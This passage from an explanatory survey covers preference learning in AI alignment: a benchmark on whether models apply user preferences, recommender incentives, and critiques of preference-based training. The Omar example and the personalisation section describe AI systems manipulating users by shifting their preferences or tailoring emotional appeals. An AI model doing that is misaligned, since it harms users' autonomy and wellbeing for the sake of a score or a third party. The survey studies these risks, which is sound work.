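|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 11% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% | 14% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54% | 13% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

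The two tests use different scoring rules, so the first two columns are not directly comparable. Still, most models could often pick out the reply that suited each situation, but relied on the preference in both situations when they wrote their own replies. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success at writing suitable replies from 18 to 27 percent. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested whether models set users' preferences aside in formal communication, and found a similar problem. Models that used preferences more often when they were appropriate also used them more often when they were not.

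One of Lu and colleagues' examples shows how much such a test depends on its authors' judgement. A user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own reply, it advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. The test counts this advice as a failure, though such a user might well agree with it. Two people who checked a revised sample of 200 pairs agreed about 99 percent of the time on when a preference applied. GPT-5.5 had invented the situations, so neither checker was the user.

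### When the system affects the choices

A system that decides what people see can influence the choices it learns from. Suppose a program puts yesterday's best-selling dish in front, and Clara is the only customer. If cake is in front on the first day, she takes it, so the program keeps cake in front and she keeps taking it. If the program had started with fruit, she would have taken fruit every day. In both cases the program seems, from the sales records, to have chosen well. Displaying the dishes at random for a few days would show that Clara's choice depends on which dish is in front.

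In Clara's case the system affects only her choices. A system might also change what people want. Suppose Omar gets 6 points of enjoyment from an evening of documentaries and 5 from an evening of short clips. After ten evenings of clips, his tastes would change, and he would get 9 points from clips and 3 from documentaries. An app can show him one or the other for 30 evenings:

| What the app shows | Total by his tastes at the time | Total by his original tastes | Total by his tastes after a month of clips |
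|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 180 | 180 | 90 |
| Clips | 230 | 150 | 270 |

An app that maximises Omar's enjoyment over the month will show clips, because changing his tastes raises the total. Nobody has to program it to change them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this as an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. An app that looked only one evening ahead would show documentaries, because they score 6 and clips score 5. Looking less far ahead removes the incentive here, though in other cases a short-sighted system could still change people's tastes by accident.

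Omar, like Sunstein's Mary, will come to prefer whichever option he gets, so asking him at the end whether he is satisfied would not show which option the app should have chosen.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises an analysis of this problem by Carroll and co-authors, who found that common training methods already implicitly favour a person's preferences at one moment over those at another. Methods that learn from demonstrations favour people's early preferences, recommender systems favour immediate engagement, and training on human feedback favours what people think after using the system. They also considered a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. If Omar would otherwise watch documentaries, this rule forbids the clips. But almost any change is worse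 by some set of preferences, so Kanwal and Tran expect that a system following the rule would often do nothing.

Some evidence suggests that online platforms affect people in such ways. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing the posts that people saw changed the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither study shows that a program has learned to change users' preferences because doing so raises its score.

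Better knowledge of a person could make such influence easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning individual preferences, but warns that a system with this knowledge could work out which arguments and emotional appeals would persuade each user. It might then gradually shift their preferences in directions that profit someone else.

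### Proposals to go beyond preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and co-authors objected to the way programs combine comparisons and also challenged three assumptions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues list these assumptions in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026): that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI systems to data about preferences is a good way to make them safe.

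Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how common such assumptions are. They found that 79 percent never defined or described values, and that 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them. But they had searched for papers that cited at least one of four well-known works, all closely associated with learning from human feedback, so their sample probably overrepresents papers that use preferences. They also report that 53 percent treated values as unchanging, but pairs of readers agreed on that question only about half the time. Smart and colleagues outline other theories of value from psychology and anthropology, but developers would still need a method for turning these theories into something they could train a system on.

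*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with everything else that affects behaviour, such as addiction, fashion and social pressure. Like the critics of preference purification, it objects that economists need some other standard to decide which of these influences to remove.

Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would also represent what a value is, why someone holds it and how it relates to their other values. Their main example is a method by Klingefjord and co-authors, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. To get past slogans, the model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some people who at first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible ended up caring about whether the girl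 could talk to mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and its result were fair.

An interview like this could reveal more about what Joe cares about than a list of his lunches. But a judgement that health is the wiser value, especially one made by other people, is not evidence that Joe prefers fruit. The interview is also a context, and Joe's answers may depend on how the language model asks its questions. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and they leave open how to tell whether an AI system is helping people think about their values or subtly manipulating them.

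Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limits on how they do it. A system should avoid increasing the conflict between someone's immediate wants and their deeper commitments. The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it. The system should not make their factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. Finally, it should not change their preferences too far or too fast. If *d*ₜ is the distance at time *t* between the preferences that someone has with the system and those they would have had otherwise, then this last limit requires

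*d*ₜ ≤ δ at every *t*, and *d*₀ + *d*₁ + … + *d*_T ≤ *B*,

where δ and *B* are the most change that the designers will allow.

The limit on change is Omar's main protection. After a month of clips, his tastes would have changed, so he would endorse the clips when he looked back. To apply the limit, designers have to choose δ and *B*, decide how to measure distance between preferences, and say what would have happened otherwise. For a teaching program, they might compare it with a human tutor. The system also has to estimate preferences that nobody can observe, so the problem of identifying them remains. Kanwal and Tran present their limits as a starting point and leave these choices open.

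Researchers who continue to work with preferences seldom claim that people have one fixed ranking. A common defence, which Halpern and colleagues give, is that people can judge an answer more easily than they can state a rule for good answers. Many researchers also think that better questioning, such as asking each person more than once or letting them decline to choose, would solve part of the problem. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes in plain words what a program has inferred from a person's comparisons, and the person can then edit the description. Leila might read that she likes short answers and add "when I'm at work". This answers the complaint that a score contains no reasons, at least for people who know their reasons. It would not help with a bias that the user is unaware of, and Biechy and colleagues showed that such a bias may also leave no trace in her choices.

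### Written principles

Some developers also write down how their systems should behave. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers according to a list of written principles. Developers then train a reward function on these comparisons and on comparisons made by people. OpenAI has published a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave.

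Edelman and colleagues think that text alone is too open to interpretation to guide a system reliably. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A principle such as "be helpful to users" could support giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. Adding another principle after something goes wrong may create unforeseen conflicts. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution still leaves the problem of combining preferences, because people also disagree about principles and about what to do when principles conflict.

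Principles can nevertheless state the kind of assumption that, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, an observer has to add to people's choices to infer their preferences. For example, a developer could write that the order in which options appear is not a reason to prefer one. People could then read this assumption and object to it, which is harder when it is part of a formula for fitting scores.
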